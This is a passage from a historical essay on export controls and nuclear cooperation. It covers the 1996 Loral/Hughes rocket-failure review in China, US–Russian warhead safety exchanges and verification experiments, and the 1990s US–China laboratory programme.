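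The public evidence suggests that the 1996 review probably shortened China's search for the fault and may have prevented another crash of a rocket with the same guidance system. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. Outside advice cannot explain all of that, because China made 44 corrections of its own after the crash, many of them to testing and quality control. However, these corrections covered everything the reviewers had recommended.

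The evidence that Chinese missiles benefited is much weaker. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in 1998 that any transfers had improved the missiles "only incrementally", though they had helped China solve one missile's guidance problem sooner. No published test data show which missile benefited or by how much. Several of the American government's assessments were classified, so stronger evidence may exist.

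Franklin, who had been a vice president at the aerospace company TRW, adds that more reliable Chinese rockets were "not a bad outcome" when most of their commercial cargo was American. People living near the launch site also stood to benefit from the improvement. Neither point excuses the companies, since they needed a licence whether or not the information did any harm.

### Penalties and the 1998 law

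Loral admitted in June 1996 that failing to seek approval had been a serious mistake, but did not admit breaking the law. On 9 January 2002 it agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend at least $6 million on export compliance, "without admitting or denying the government's charges". The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation.

In 1996 Hughes told the State Department that its employees had exported nothing without authorization. In December 2002 the department charged Hughes and Boeing, which had bought its satellite business, with 123 violations connected with seven satellite projects. The companies settled on 5 March 2003 for $32 million, including $12 million for past and future spending on compliance. They acknowledged "the nature and seriousness of the offenses charged" and the harm that such offences could cause, and said they regretted not obtaining licences. They conceded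 much more than Loral had. Without the compliance spending, their fine was $20 million and Loral's was $14 million, a smaller gap than between the settlement totals.

Congress had already passed a defence law in 1998 that returned all commercial satellites to the munitions list, and so to State Department licensing, from 15 March 1999. The law required a Pentagon-approved control plan, as well as monitors at technical discussions and launches, and made the companies pay for the monitoring. It also required a licence for any investigation of a launch failure. The Pentagon began hiring 39 more staff for the work.

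The change slowed exports that had nothing to do with China. By late 1999, Franklin writes, the State Department had approved only a few licences under the new system and was applying strict procedures even to France and Canada. Universities working on scientific satellites with foreign partners had to consider registering as munitions contractors. Berkeley began to register, while Stanford withdrew from one international project instead. Franklin was writing only months after the law took effect, so some of these problems may have come from the switch to a new system, but the burden on universities came from treating research satellites as weapons.

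Under the original safeguards, the handbook for monitors warned that the risk of technology transfer was highest after a crash, and told them to oversee the recovery of debris and the investigation. But there was no workable way to authorize the investigation itself. The approved scope covered a planned launch, and explaining a failed one required discussing exactly what the licences prohibited. A company could apply for a new licence, but it could not be sure of an answer in time. In 1996 Loral wanted the reviewers' findings by 10 May, less than three weeks after they first met, because it had to decide whether to put its next satellite on a Chinese rocket.

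The 1998 law made clear that a crash investigation needed a licence and a monitor, but it did not ensure a quick decision. When officials approved the launch, they could have prepared for a crash by naming the people who would review the engineers' findings and setting them a deadline. They could also have decided in advance whether Western engineers were allowed to tell the Chinese that an explanation did not fit the data. Pointing this out was the most useful thing the engineers did and the hardest to separate from improving the rocket.

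There was little time to test the new rules in China. American sanctions over weapons proliferation blocked satellite exports there from September 2001, and as of October 2003 China had made no commercial satellite launches since 2000.

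## US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear exchanges, 1961–2005

The United States shared an idea about warhead safety with the Soviet Union a quarter of a century before it let American satellites fly on Chinese rockets, even though warheads are a more sensitive subject than rockets. By 2000, American and Russian weapons engineers were meeting in a closed Russian city to compare ways of dismantling warheads.

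### Coded locks

In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links, or PALs, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The American government wanted Soviet weapons to have them too, and that December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech.

The idea of a coded lock on a warhead was easy to share because it takes only a sentence to explain. A Soviet engineer who heard it learned that such a lock was feasible and that the Americans thought it worth having, but not how the American lock checked its code or where it sat in the warhead. Soviet designers could build their own version without showing their weapons to anyone. The risk of proliferation was also low, since a lock makes a bomb harder to use and doesn't help anyone build one.

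Help with an advanced lock is harder to give safely. Designers can place the lock deep inside the warhead, so that tampering with it disables the weapon. An adviser on such a lock needs to know something about the surrounding circuits, so the advice soon extends to the warhead itself.

### Measuring each other's explosions

US and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together because their governments could not agree on how to check the size of underground nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but this disagreement kept it from being ratified.

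The Soviet Union wanted to measure earth tremors from many miles away. The United States preferred a method called CORRTEX. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that this method required an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the blast. The shock wave crushes the cable from the near end, and an instrument tracks how fast the cable shortens by sending electrical pulses that bounce back from the crushed end. A bigger explosion crushes the cable faster, so analysts who know the surrounding rock can calculate the yield, or energy released.

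In 1987 both governments sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. This led to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country exploded a bomb at its own test site while scientists from both measured the yield. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this was the first time that scientists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories were able to work together. The foreign ministers signed the agreement for the experiment in Moscow in May 1988.

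The two sides had settled the main terms the previous December. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the explosions would have yields of between 100 and 150 kilotons and that either method could be used. Because both sides knew the range beforehand, the visitors would learn fairly little about the weapon from an accurate measurement, which would mainly show whether the method worked.

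The cable could still have revealed more than the yield. In Hecker's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, a collection of participants' recollections, the Soviet scientist Evgeny Avrorin says Soviet specialists feared that the bomb's electromagnetic pulse would cause interference in the American cable, and that this interference would carry sensitive information about the device. At first they had trouble even explaining the concern without disclosing something secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the pulse, which CORRTEX did not need.

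Filtering out the secret part of the signal was safer than relying on a promise not to look at it, but this approach works only if the secret part can be separated from the useful part. That was possible here because the two lay at different frequencies.

Soviet experts made their measurements at the Nevada Test Site on 17 August 1988, and American scientists made theirs at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The National Research Council's *Overcoming Impediments to U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) lists some practical obstacles, including controlling the access of large foreign teams and searching sophisticated equipment for planted intelligence devices. Both governments authorized the senior managers leading the teams to resolve urgent problems. The American monitors who later oversaw satellite launches in China had much less authority to make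 decisions on the spot.

In an official statement on the Nevada test, the United States said that the experiment was meant to help the two sides agree on verification so that the treaty could be ratified (Reagan Library, 1988). In another statement, which the Reagan Library (1988) dates to the day of the Semipalatinsk test, it called CORRTEX effective and unintrusive and said that Moscow should now be able to accept its routine use. Given that date, the assessment is very unlikely to have rested on a full technical analysis of the test.

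The Soviet preference for measuring explosions from a distance had some merit too. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used seismic waves to estimate the Semipalatinsk explosion's yield at 113 kilotons, within the agreed range. One explosion was not enough to show which method was better. The political problem was easier to solve, and the treaty was ratified in 1990.

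### From physics to fences

After the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of the US and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits, and their scientists began proposing joint work. Much of the early work was on unclassified physics. Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart in the closed city of Sarov, for example, used explosives to generate extremely strong electric currents and magnetic fields. Both laboratories had studied this for decades and could publish the results without describing a warhead.

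The physics had some bearing on weapons work. Lev Ryabev, then a senior official at Minatom, Russia's atomic energy ministry, says in Hecker's roundtable that it offered no practical solutions for warheads. He adds that it deepened the institutes' understanding of basic science and had a positive effect on the Russians who maintained the weapons. The American government came to regard this as a benefit because it wanted the people responsible for Russia's weapons to remain competent, though a strict reviewer might have counted it as a harm.

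The cooperation soon extended to nuclear material. Some Minatom facilities were receiving less than a tenth of their normal budgets, which made theft and careless exports more likely. Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov institute describes the topics of this early period as "high-energy-density physics and fences". The Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Decision Directives* credits the laboratory programme with creating the mutual respect that made further work on nuclear security possible.

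Designing better fences for nuclear sites shows foreigners where the plutonium is and how a thief might reach it, although it doesn't teach anyone to build a bomb. Russia accepted some of this exposure. According to the National Research Council, security improved considerably at more than 25 Minatom facilities holding tens of tons of nuclear material. A related project supplied the Russian defence ministry with more than 120 perimeter protection systems and with devices to test people for alcohol and drugs. Many other Russian nuclear facilities remained outside the programme.

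Scientists still needed permission for fairly ordinary contacts. In *The Beginnings of the American Lab-to-Lab Export Control Interactions*, Lundy recalls that the Department of Energy had to approve a paper he gave at a seminar on a Volga riverboat in June 1993. It also gave him permission to present estimates of Russian and American warhead numbers, with caveats, although the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had just published them.

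Lundy had learned two years earlier that the rival countries classified different information. The United Nations had asked each of the five recognised nuclear powers to send one expert to help draw up a list of weapons-related items for inspectors in Iraq. Each expert followed his own country's classification rules, and the differences soon became apparent. Such differences make joint work riskier, because a scientist can follow his own country's rules exactly and still say something that the other side regards as secret.

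Some American laboratory managers thought officials in Washington were the bigger obstacle. David Nokes of Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, says that every activity had to go through a cumbersome interagency process and that many officials involved still viewed Russia as an enemy. In December 1992, Russian experts asked for talks on dismantling warheads safely. While the American government considered its answer, Sandia began a series of seminars on safety and security with the State Department's approval.

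Six Americans and about 30 Russians met in Yekaterinburg in July 1993. Workshops on containers, hazardous materials and explosives followed, and by the end of September 40 small projects, worth $500,000 in total, were under way. Sandia had also set aside $1 million for coordination and early joint work. Roger Hagengruber, the vice president who arranged this, says that at least 80% of the government money was spent in Russia.

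Sandia was designing a storage container to protect pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, against fire and impact. The work raised questions of secrecy because the designers needed to know the size and heat output of Russian pits, which both reveal something about the weapon. Rady Ilkaev, who led the Russian side of the project, decided which information was essential and dismissed the rest. Because he understood both warheads and containers, he could do this much faster than a committee.

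### The warhead safety agreement of 1994

Sandia's seminars were a temporary arrangement while the governments prepared a formal agreement. They showed officials that laboratory experts could handle sensitive discussions. The Russians presented a draft agreement in October 1993, and negotiators finished the text after three short rounds in the first half of 1994. The governments signed the resulting Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) agreement on 16 December 1994, and it took effect on 1 June 1995.

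The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) permitted three subjects:

- the safety and security of warheads, and of the materials in them, during dismantlement
- the protection of warheads and their components "through external means", such as containers and guarded transport
- the technical assessment of public information about warhead design, and recommendations on what should be published

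The third subject was unusual for rivals to share, since each wanted to keep its designs from the other. But both wanted to keep bomb designs from everyone else. Neither could do this alone, because information one country released as harmless might fill a gap in what the other had released.

A steering committee supervised the exchange. Its members represented the American energy and defence departments and the two corresponding Russian ministries. The committee had to approve the programme of work by consensus, so any of the four bodies could block a proposal. Under the committee, a coordinating group drafted proposals and working groups dealt with individual subjects.

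The participants could exchange only unclassified information, but either side could mark a document as sensitive. The recipient then had to limit the number of people who saw it and could not pass it to a third country without clear consent. This created a category between secret and public, which Vorontsova describes as information that only American and Russian specialists could exchange with each other. She considers the procedures for handling it one of the programme's achievements.

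In March 1996 President Bill Clinton approved a broader programme of cooperation with Russia on maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-47* (1996) listed three permitted areas: basic science and computing, warhead safety and security, and the monitoring of a complete test ban. It prohibited work with direct applications to weapon design or military performance. If either country proposed a subject outside the list, the matter went to the president. Until he decided, American officials could discuss it only enough to understand what the Russians wanted.

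The directive was secret, but the Clinton Library has since made it public in *Declassified Documents Concerning PDD/NSC 47*. One of its stated aims was to improve American understanding of Russia's weapons programme, and it ordered that everything learned be passed to the relevant agencies. Russian security officials who suspected that the exchange was partly an intelligence operation were therefore partly right.

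Russia worked from much looser written guidance. Ryabev recalls that President Boris Yeltsin set only general goals for the test ban, and that specialists at the nuclear institutes wrote the detailed instructions. For WSSX, Minatom drafted the details under the general direction of the foreign ministry. Some Russian agencies objected to parts of the agreement. Individual scientists also received instructions. The veteran weapons designer Arkady Brish, for example, was told by his minister that he could explain broad approaches to an American audience but should not go into details.

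Work on an approved subject could still be stopped. Computing was on the permitted list, and specialists from five American and Russian laboratories had held successful workshops on it since 1992. These stopped after 1997, when the head of the Energy Department's scientific computing programme ruled that his office could not fund them. The Russians also believed that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had promised them modern high-speed computers, but the State and Commerce departments did not allow their export. According to Jerry Freedman, who worked on the programme in Washington, this remained a sore point for years.

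### What the warhead exchange produced

Work on storage and transport, the least sensitive subject, progressed fastest. German Smirnov, who co-chaired the working group on it, says the low sensitivity made progress easier. Russia received railway cars, protective equipment and tools for emergency teams, much of it through the wider American assistance programme. The first formal workshop on the safety of dismantlement did not take place until June 2000, in Sarov, seven and a half years after the Russians asked to discuss the subject.

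That workshop produced one of the clearest examples of useful help. Some explosive parts are hard to separate from other components when technicians take a warhead apart. Specialists from the Livermore laboratory explained that they had dissolved the explosive with a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide. The Russian specialists said the United States "has given us a gift". The method solved a dangerous problem and revealed little about how an American warhead works, although it did show something about which materials the Americans had to separate.

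The largest joint project developed ways to monitor warheads in storage and transit. Sandia and VNIIA, a Moscow institute with a similar role, developed a system called AMIS to check a warhead's condition inside its container. VNIIA tested a comparable American system while Sandia tested AMIS, and both systems worked. Because the sensors monitored the container and its surroundings, the two sides could test much of the technology without opening a warhead or explaining its design.

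A follow-up project, TOBOS, took the system to a Russian defence ministry research centre near St Petersburg, where engineers tested versions for storage sites, road vehicles and trains. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA thinks this was the only project under the exchange in which weapons laboratories and military agencies from both countries took an active part. Some of the technology was later installed at Russian military facilities.

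After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the two countries added work on detecting and responding to nuclear terrorism. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* counts more than 36 such projects. No participant in Hecker's roundtable reports a leak from the exchange, though they might never have learned of a successful one.

### Why the exchange lapsed in 2005

When the agreement came up for renewal in 2000, the two governments widened its scope to include cooperation on warhead dismantlement, in what Paul White of Los Alamos calls a "deliberately ambiguous statement". The laboratories used this opening to study how one country could show another that it was really destroying warheads. They held dozens of workshops and other activities on the subject, and laboratories that did not design weapons also took part.

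Several participants think the wider scope damaged the exchange. Research on making dismantlement safer can stay fairly general, but proving that a particular warhead has been destroyed requires details about it. Rodion Voznyuk, of the weapons institute in Snezhinsk, says that the authorities rejected a proposal to model dismantlement on computers, and that in 2003 politicians told his institute not to sign new contracts. Greg Mann of Sandia thinks the Americans were also at fault for loading the programme with other projects.

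The governments had to agree before adding a subject to the original list. The vague wording of 2000 weakened this control somewhat by letting scientists begin work without a clear decision on how far they could go. Disagreement therefore came later, over individual projects.

Money and legal liability also hindered the joint work. The United States had paid more than Russia from the start because Russia could not pay its planned share in the 1990s. By the early 2000s VNIIA's finances had improved and it was more interested in science than in small contracts, but its work with the American laboratories was slowing. Officials on both sides had also become reluctant to approve contracts because they were unsure who would pay for any damage. The 1994 agreement barred claims over the use of exchanged information, but much of the later work went beyond exchanging information.

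The agreement expired in 2005. In 2006 the United States proposed additional documents on liability and intellectual property, but long discussions produced no legal basis for new contracts. Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Russia's nuclear agency, suggested in 2008 that the two countries drop the expanded wording and negotiate a separate agreement on research. Sandia had no new projects by 2006 and finished the remaining ones by 2009.

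Hagengruber blames clumsy government involvement, which he says wasted money and strained relationships. He also says that companies and former officials sought personal gain from the programmes, and that this encouraged Russia's security service to take a harder line. He ran the early effort and has reasons to prefer the period when laboratories had more freedom. But both Americans and Russians complained that the programme had lost its focus, which makes that complaint more persuasive.

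### Technical trust and political permission

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues more generally that the success of such help depends on the complexity of the technology. A state can share a simple safety idea without much contact, but a complex technology has to fit the recipient's own weapons, and much of the knowledge needed to make it work is tacit. Sharing that knowledge takes long discussions between specialists, who will be willing to talk only if they trust each other not to exploit what they learn.

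Ding compares four cases: the sharing of warhead locks (PALs) with Moscow in the 1960s, American help to Russia after the Cold War, the refusal to share the locks with China in the 1990s, and the limited help given to Pakistan after September 2001. His interviews with people involved suggest that American scientists could help foreign colleagues with a secret technology by steering them away from dead ends, without describing American designs.

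Suppose a Russian engineer is considering two ways to build a lock into a warhead, and an American knows that one of them fails when the weapon gets hot. The American can advise against that one, saving the Russian months of work, without saying what the United States uses instead. The Russian can infer from the warning that the Americans have probably tried the idea. He must also describe his plans first and then trust a rival who won't explain his reasons. Otherwise, he might suspect the American of steering him away from the better design.

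An alternative explanation is that states help each other when political relations are good or when they are especially afraid of an accident, and that friendships between scientists make little difference. Good relations alone don't easily explain why the United States shared the idea of PALs in the early 1960s, during some of the worst years of the Cold War. But it could have done so because it feared an accidental war, or because sharing the idea required almost nothing of it.

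Russia in the 1990s fits both explanations, because political relations and trust between scientists improved together. The order of the work gives Ding some support, since the two sides first measured explosions, then worked on containers, and only later on dismantlement. Avrorin says the 1988 experiment taught the two sides to work together at the edge of classified subjects. But the experiment took place because Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power had improved relations, so the trust came partly from politics. Russian institutes also needed money, and VNIIA's former director admits that curiosity and "materialistic interest" were the initial motives.

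The 1996 directive is direct evidence for the political explanation. The White House stated that the programme could take place only if relations with Russia were positive, and that its pace and scope would depend on Russian foreign and defence policy. It did not list trust between the scientists as a condition.

The way cooperation ended also points to politics. By 2005 specialists from the two countries had worked together for more than a decade and wanted to extend the exchange, but it lapsed. Bunn's *Steps for Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* describes a sharper break in 2014. After Russia seized Crimea, the United States cut off work on nuclear energy and science, and Russia then ended almost all cooperation on nuclear security. Russian laboratory experts told many of their American counterparts that they could no longer even discuss such matters by email.

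These endings are consistent with Ding's argument that trust is necessary, though not sufficient, for sharing complex technology. They suggest that political leaders decide whether an exchange takes place, while trust affects how much the specialists can do once it starts. The evidence for the effect of trust comes largely from participants. Vorontsova goes further, saying WSSX showed that sensitive cooperation was possible "in the absence of political friendship". That may be true of the program's last years, but cooperation did not last long under those conditions.

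### A machine that answers yes or no

Specialists also looked for ways to depend less on trust. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a device for checking a plutonium weapon component inside a closed container. The device measured the component in detail but displayed only the answers to questions agreed beforehand. Engineers call the parts that withhold the other data an information barrier.

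One of the questions was whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, two forms (isotopes) of plutonium, was below 0.1. Weapons makers prefer material with little plutonium-240. A component with 6% plutonium-240 and 94% plutonium-239 has a ratio of about 0.06, so the answer is yes. Plutonium from spent civilian reactor fuel might contain 24% plutonium-240 and 60% plutonium-239. That ratio is 0.4, so the answer is no. The inspector sees only a green or red light and never learns the exact ratio.

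The device had several parts:

- A gamma-ray detector recorded radiation at the energies typical of each isotope, and a neutron detector helped to estimate the amount of plutonium.
- A computer analysed the readings and compared the results with the agreed thresholds.
- A shielded enclosure and a data barrier kept the readings from reaching anyone outside, and only the yes-or-no results passed to the lights.
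- A security circuit cut the power if someone opened the enclosure, so that the readings would be lost.

The principle resembles that of the 1988 cable filter, which removed a part of the signal that nobody needed, except that the Los Alamos computer had to use the secret data before discarding them. In effect, the computer carried out the national security review, thousands of times faster than an official and with no discretion.

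The questions have to be fixed in advance. If the inspector could change the threshold, he could ask whether the ratio was below 0.05, then try 0.025 or 0.075 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten questions would narrow a value between 0 and 0.1 to within about 0.0001. But a single yes proves fairly little, because a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would give the same result as a real component. The device at Los Alamos therefore also checked other properties, such as the mass and symmetry of the plutonium, although each extra question that made cheating harder also revealed a little more.

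The remaining difficulty is that both sides must trust the device. The host, the country that owns the warhead, has reason to fear that a device built by the inspector secretly stores or transmits the measurements. If the host builds it instead, the inspector has reason to doubt the result, because the device could have been rigged to show a green light whatever is in the container.

The two sides can jointly examine the device beforehand and test it on harmless material. They can also build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. But once a device has measured a real warhead component, the host is unlikely to let the inspector take the device home, since it might retain traces of the data. Random selection also cannot expose a trick hidden in every copy if it is too small to find, such as one in a computer chip.

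Even close allies have found warhead verification difficult. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers the two countries' joint work on it from 2000 to 2015. In one exercise in 2010 and 2011, participants acted out the monitored dismantlement of a warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed how easily confidence in the process could be disrupted, and notes that verification depends on good faith as well as suitable technology.

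The United States and Russia never relied on such a device. White says neither government has put into practice the methods for monitoring dismantlement that their laboratories developed under WSSX.

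## The US–China nuclear laboratory programme, 1994–1998

While American weapons laboratories were expanding their work with Russia, they also tried to start a similar programme with China. The Chinese programme was smaller and much more closely supervised. It dealt mainly with securing nuclear material and monitoring a nuclear test ban, and none of its approved topics concerned warheads themselves.

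The laboratories usually called the programme lab-to-lab cooperation with China, or CLL. Other participants called it the Arms Control Technical Exchange (ACE), and officials in Washington also used "China Arms Control Exchange".

### From a white paper to a programme

Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, first visited China in March 1994. At a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing he found security practices "lax or non-existent", and he worried that the weapons sites might be no better. In June he took a white paper proposing cooperation to Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, followed with a joint proposal dated 21 July.

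Later that month Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, wrote to ask the Department of Energy to set up contacts between its weapons scientists and their Chinese counterparts, limited at first to nuclear arms control and nonproliferation. Other subjects, such as chemical weapons or the environment, could be added case by case. Prindle, who managed Sandia's China projects, dates the programme from this letter. Hecker objects that "it wasn't quite that simple", because the contacts went back more than a decade and the laboratories had already drafted a plan. The two accounts are compatible, since the idea came from the scientists and the State Department then gave them permission for part of it.

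Marco Di Capua, a physicist at Livermore, describes the State Department's conditions in his chapter of Johnston and colleagues' assessment. The contacts had to be exploratory, since the two governments had no formal agreement covering them. They could not breach American sanctions on China or lead the public to think the United States was helping the Chinese weapons programme. Each country also paid its own costs, whereas in Russia the Americans paid for much of the work.

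American officials had two practical reasons to agree. Negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban were under way, and China, which Di Capua calls "the wild card", had never negotiated a nuclear arms control treaty. The officials also suspected Chinese organisations of supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme. They hoped the exchange would persuade Chinese weapons scientists that a country could let others check its compliance with a treaty without giving away its secrets.

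In January 1995 the directors of the three laboratories proposed cooperation to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The academy accepted that year.

### Six agencies and two steering committees

An interagency group supervised the American side. The State Department chaired it, and the other members came from the Energy and Defense departments, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the National Security Council and the White House science office. In 1995 the group approved four subjects:

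- the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material
- atmospheric science related to nonproliferation
- technologies for monitoring nuclear materials and processes
- technical issues in monitoring a test ban

It later added export control. Even within this permitted list, scientists needed the Energy Department's approval in advance for each activity.

A steering committee with one scientist from each laboratory managed the work. It drew up plans, divided the tasks and reported to the interagency group. The chair rotated, and whoever held it spoke for all three laboratories, so that the Chinese did not hear three different offers. At its peak the programme funded the equivalent of about six full-time scientists, two at each laboratory, and six agencies oversaw their work.

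China had a similar arrangement. A steering committee of scientists from the academy approved all contacts with the Americans. COSTIND, the military commission for defence science and industry, funded the academy and gave final approval for its activities.

After visiting in October 1994, Hecker thought the academy had "surprising independence". Prindle describes tighter control, and her account fits at least the case of the institute that had run China's nuclear tests, which COSTIND had still not allowed to take part by June 1998. That spring China also divided responsibility for arms control among the foreign ministry, a new army department and a civilian successor to COSTIND. Officials promised to honour existing agreements, but the institutes' directors expected to need new procedures for any further agreements.

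### How export control became a workshop

Export control was not on the original list of subjects, although it suited American policy well. The US government wanted China to stop risky nuclear sales, which takes technical knowledge as well as political will. Weapons scientists can often tell whether a vacuum pump is meant for a food factory or a uranium enrichment plant, which is difficult for customs officers.

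Under the programme's procedures, laboratory scientists proposed a workshop, and any of its reviewers could stop it. The steering committee judged whether both governments might accept the workshop and, if so, put it in the work plan. The interagency group had to add the subject to the permitted list, and the Energy Department then had to approve the workshop itself. In China, the academy's committee and COSTIND had to agree. Before travelling, the American delegation sent a description of its plans to the embassy in Beijing, where the ambassador could still refuse the visit.

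The workshop took place in August 1997 at the academy's theoretical institute in Beijing. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, the academy's main site in Sichuan. Scientists from Sandia and Los Alamos explained how American weapons laboratories help decide which goods need a licence, review applications and train customs officers. They also described how the United States controls international scientific contacts, including the kind of review the workshop itself had gone through.

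The organisers coordinated the workshop closely with official talks on export control. In the same week, China's State Council issued new rules on nuclear exports. The workshop cannot have caused the rules, but the academy could use it to argue for a role in applying them. One of its representatives said that its experts knew the critical technologies and "the government has to listen to us". He had reason to say this because in 1997 the academy was competing with two other institutes for technical work on arms control.

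The American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment. The organisers had hoped that scientists from China's civilian nuclear corporation would also attend, but Prindle reports that the exchange they wanted between the two sides did not occur. Some participants also misunderstood what China would have to promise to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules.

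In mid-1998 the Energy Department had yet to approve a second workshop, for a civilian institute. By then American officials were dealing directly with their Chinese counterparts on export control and planned to link the scientists' work more closely to those talks.

### Visitors, hosts and permitted areas

Di Capua lists seven risks that the organisers saw from the start. Three concerned secrets: visitors might spy, someone might break export control law by passing on technology, and the Chinese academy might use the meetings to identify experts and technologies to target later.

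The other four were political. Scientists might discuss a subject before American agencies had agreed on a policy, or confuse negotiations already under way. A mishap, real or imagined, could end the programme or someone's career, and a security mistake could lead to accusations of spying. The review therefore protected the government from embarrassment and the scientists from suspicion, in addition to protecting secrets.

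At Livermore, counterintelligence staff arranged background checks on the Chinese visitors. They advised American participants on how to handle elicitation, the practice of drawing out sensitive information through apparently casual conversation, and warned them based on the experiences of earlier hosts and travellers. They also interviewed travellers on their return, which sometimes revealed areas that needed more or different security.

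The laboratory restricted Chinese visitors' access by zone. They could not enter the fenced areas for classified work, except for protocol visits to the director's office. With an escort, they could visit selected buildings where staff did unclassified work, and public areas such as the cafeteria and visitors' centre.

Americans going to China brought their own interpreters, travelled as a group and arranged their own hotels. They spoke English even if they knew Chinese, which presumably helped the whole group follow what each member said. Embassy officials briefed them on Chinese politics and heard their impressions. The embassy then reported to Washington on the results of each visit.

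Di Capua describes the approval of topics and activities but no separate review of each talk. The closest equivalent began in August 1996, when Livermore had an arms control specialist with nuclear weapons experience start checking every proposed visit from a sensitive country for subjects that needed the Energy Department's approval. *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, describes this check.

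The audit found that from 1994 to 1996 the government checked the backgrounds of 39% of Livermore's Chinese visitors, but only 2% at Los Alamos and 1% at Sandia. Di Capua says that Los Alamos and Sandia had security programmes similar to Livermore's, but this was evidently not true of background checks. The Energy Department had partly exempted the two laboratories from the checks in 1994 because the paperwork was causing delays and cancellations. They had to request a check only if a visitor would enter a security area or discuss a sensitive subject.

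These figures cover all Chinese visitors, and the share may have been higher for those in the exchange. Detecting nuclear explosions was on the department's list of sensitive subjects, so a visit about monitoring the test ban should have required a check despite the exemption. But the department relied on hosts to say whether a subject was sensitive, and many found the criteria confusing. GAO examined 167 visits that the laboratories had not marked as sensitive and found many that seemed to need review. One was a Russian visit to Los Alamos about detecting secret nuclear tests.

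Background checks had limited effect. Officials asked agencies such as the FBI and CIA whether they had damaging information about a visitor. If an agency did, the department rarely refused the visit and was more likely to tighten the escort or limit the visitor to certain buildings and subjects. The department told the auditors they had overstated the value of these checks. The auditors found 13 people with suspected links to foreign intelligence who had entered Los Alamos or Sandia without a check, but they could not confirm that any of these visits had harmed security.

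The choice of topics mattered more because so little was known about many of the visitors. A spy at a session on door alarms would learn little about other subjects, but he could still find out who worked on what. A list of permitted topics does little to prevent that.

### Weather models and a vault near Beijing

In its first two years the programme held five major workshops and many smaller meetings. The participants also started joint projects, including one on atmospheric modelling that began at a workshop in the United States in June 1997.

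After a secret underground explosion, radioactive gas may leak out and drift for days before it reaches a monitoring station. Analysts then use wind records to estimate where and when the gas escaped, and how much. Two countries can agree on what a station detected but disagree about the source because they use different models. Livermore, Los Alamos and the academy's theoretical institute planned to spend two years comparing their methods on sample problems, using data from China's weather bureau. The same models can help in emergencies such as reactor accidents. The project also put American scientists in touch with an institute that did theoretical work on warheads, though it didn't require anyone to discuss that work.

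The largest project demonstrated how to protect and account for nuclear material. It took place in a vault-like room containing real nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute about 45 kilometres southwest of central Beijing. The organisers wanted to show Chinese officials and plant managers how separate security measures could work together.

China provided the room, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it. The United States provided security sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and software for measurements and record-keeping. Scientists from the two countries had worked together beforehand to agree on the technical details.

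One of the Chinese instruments was a neutron coincidence counter. When an atom of plutonium splits, it usually releases several neutrons at almost the same moment. The counter detects neutrons that arrive together, which helps to distinguish them from background neutrons. It can therefore estimate the amount of plutonium in a closed container. Uranium splits by itself much less often, so a related instrument uses a small neutron source to make it split.

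The software compares such measurements with the records. If the ledger lists 500 grams and the counter reads 495, with a margin of error of 10 grams, the two agree. If the counter reads 450, someone has to account for about 50 grams. This accounting can reveal a theft by an employee who is allowed past the alarms and entry controls meant to stop thieves.

Sources disagree about the date of the demonstration. Hecker, writing 28 years later, puts it in June 1998. Di Capua says it opened on 21 July 1998, shortly after President Clinton's visit to Beijing. July is more likely, because Di Capua wrote only a year afterwards and Prindle, writing just before the event, also expected it in July.

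The demonstration was a fairly safe way to share useful knowledge. The equipment revealed little about either country's weapons, and scientists from all four weapons laboratories wrote a guide to the methods in English and Chinese. But the host was a civilian institute, whose president had told Hecker that it had done no weapons research since 1970. The sites that had worried Hecker most belonged to the academy, and the successful demonstration did not make them any safer unless the academy adopted the same methods. In late 1998 the two sides planned to apply one of the techniques at a working Chinese fuel plant.

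### What China declined to discuss

China also set limits. The academy declined a joint study of seismic signals from mining because it was outside the academy's scope, and the test institute declined it to keep the yields of its past explosions secret.

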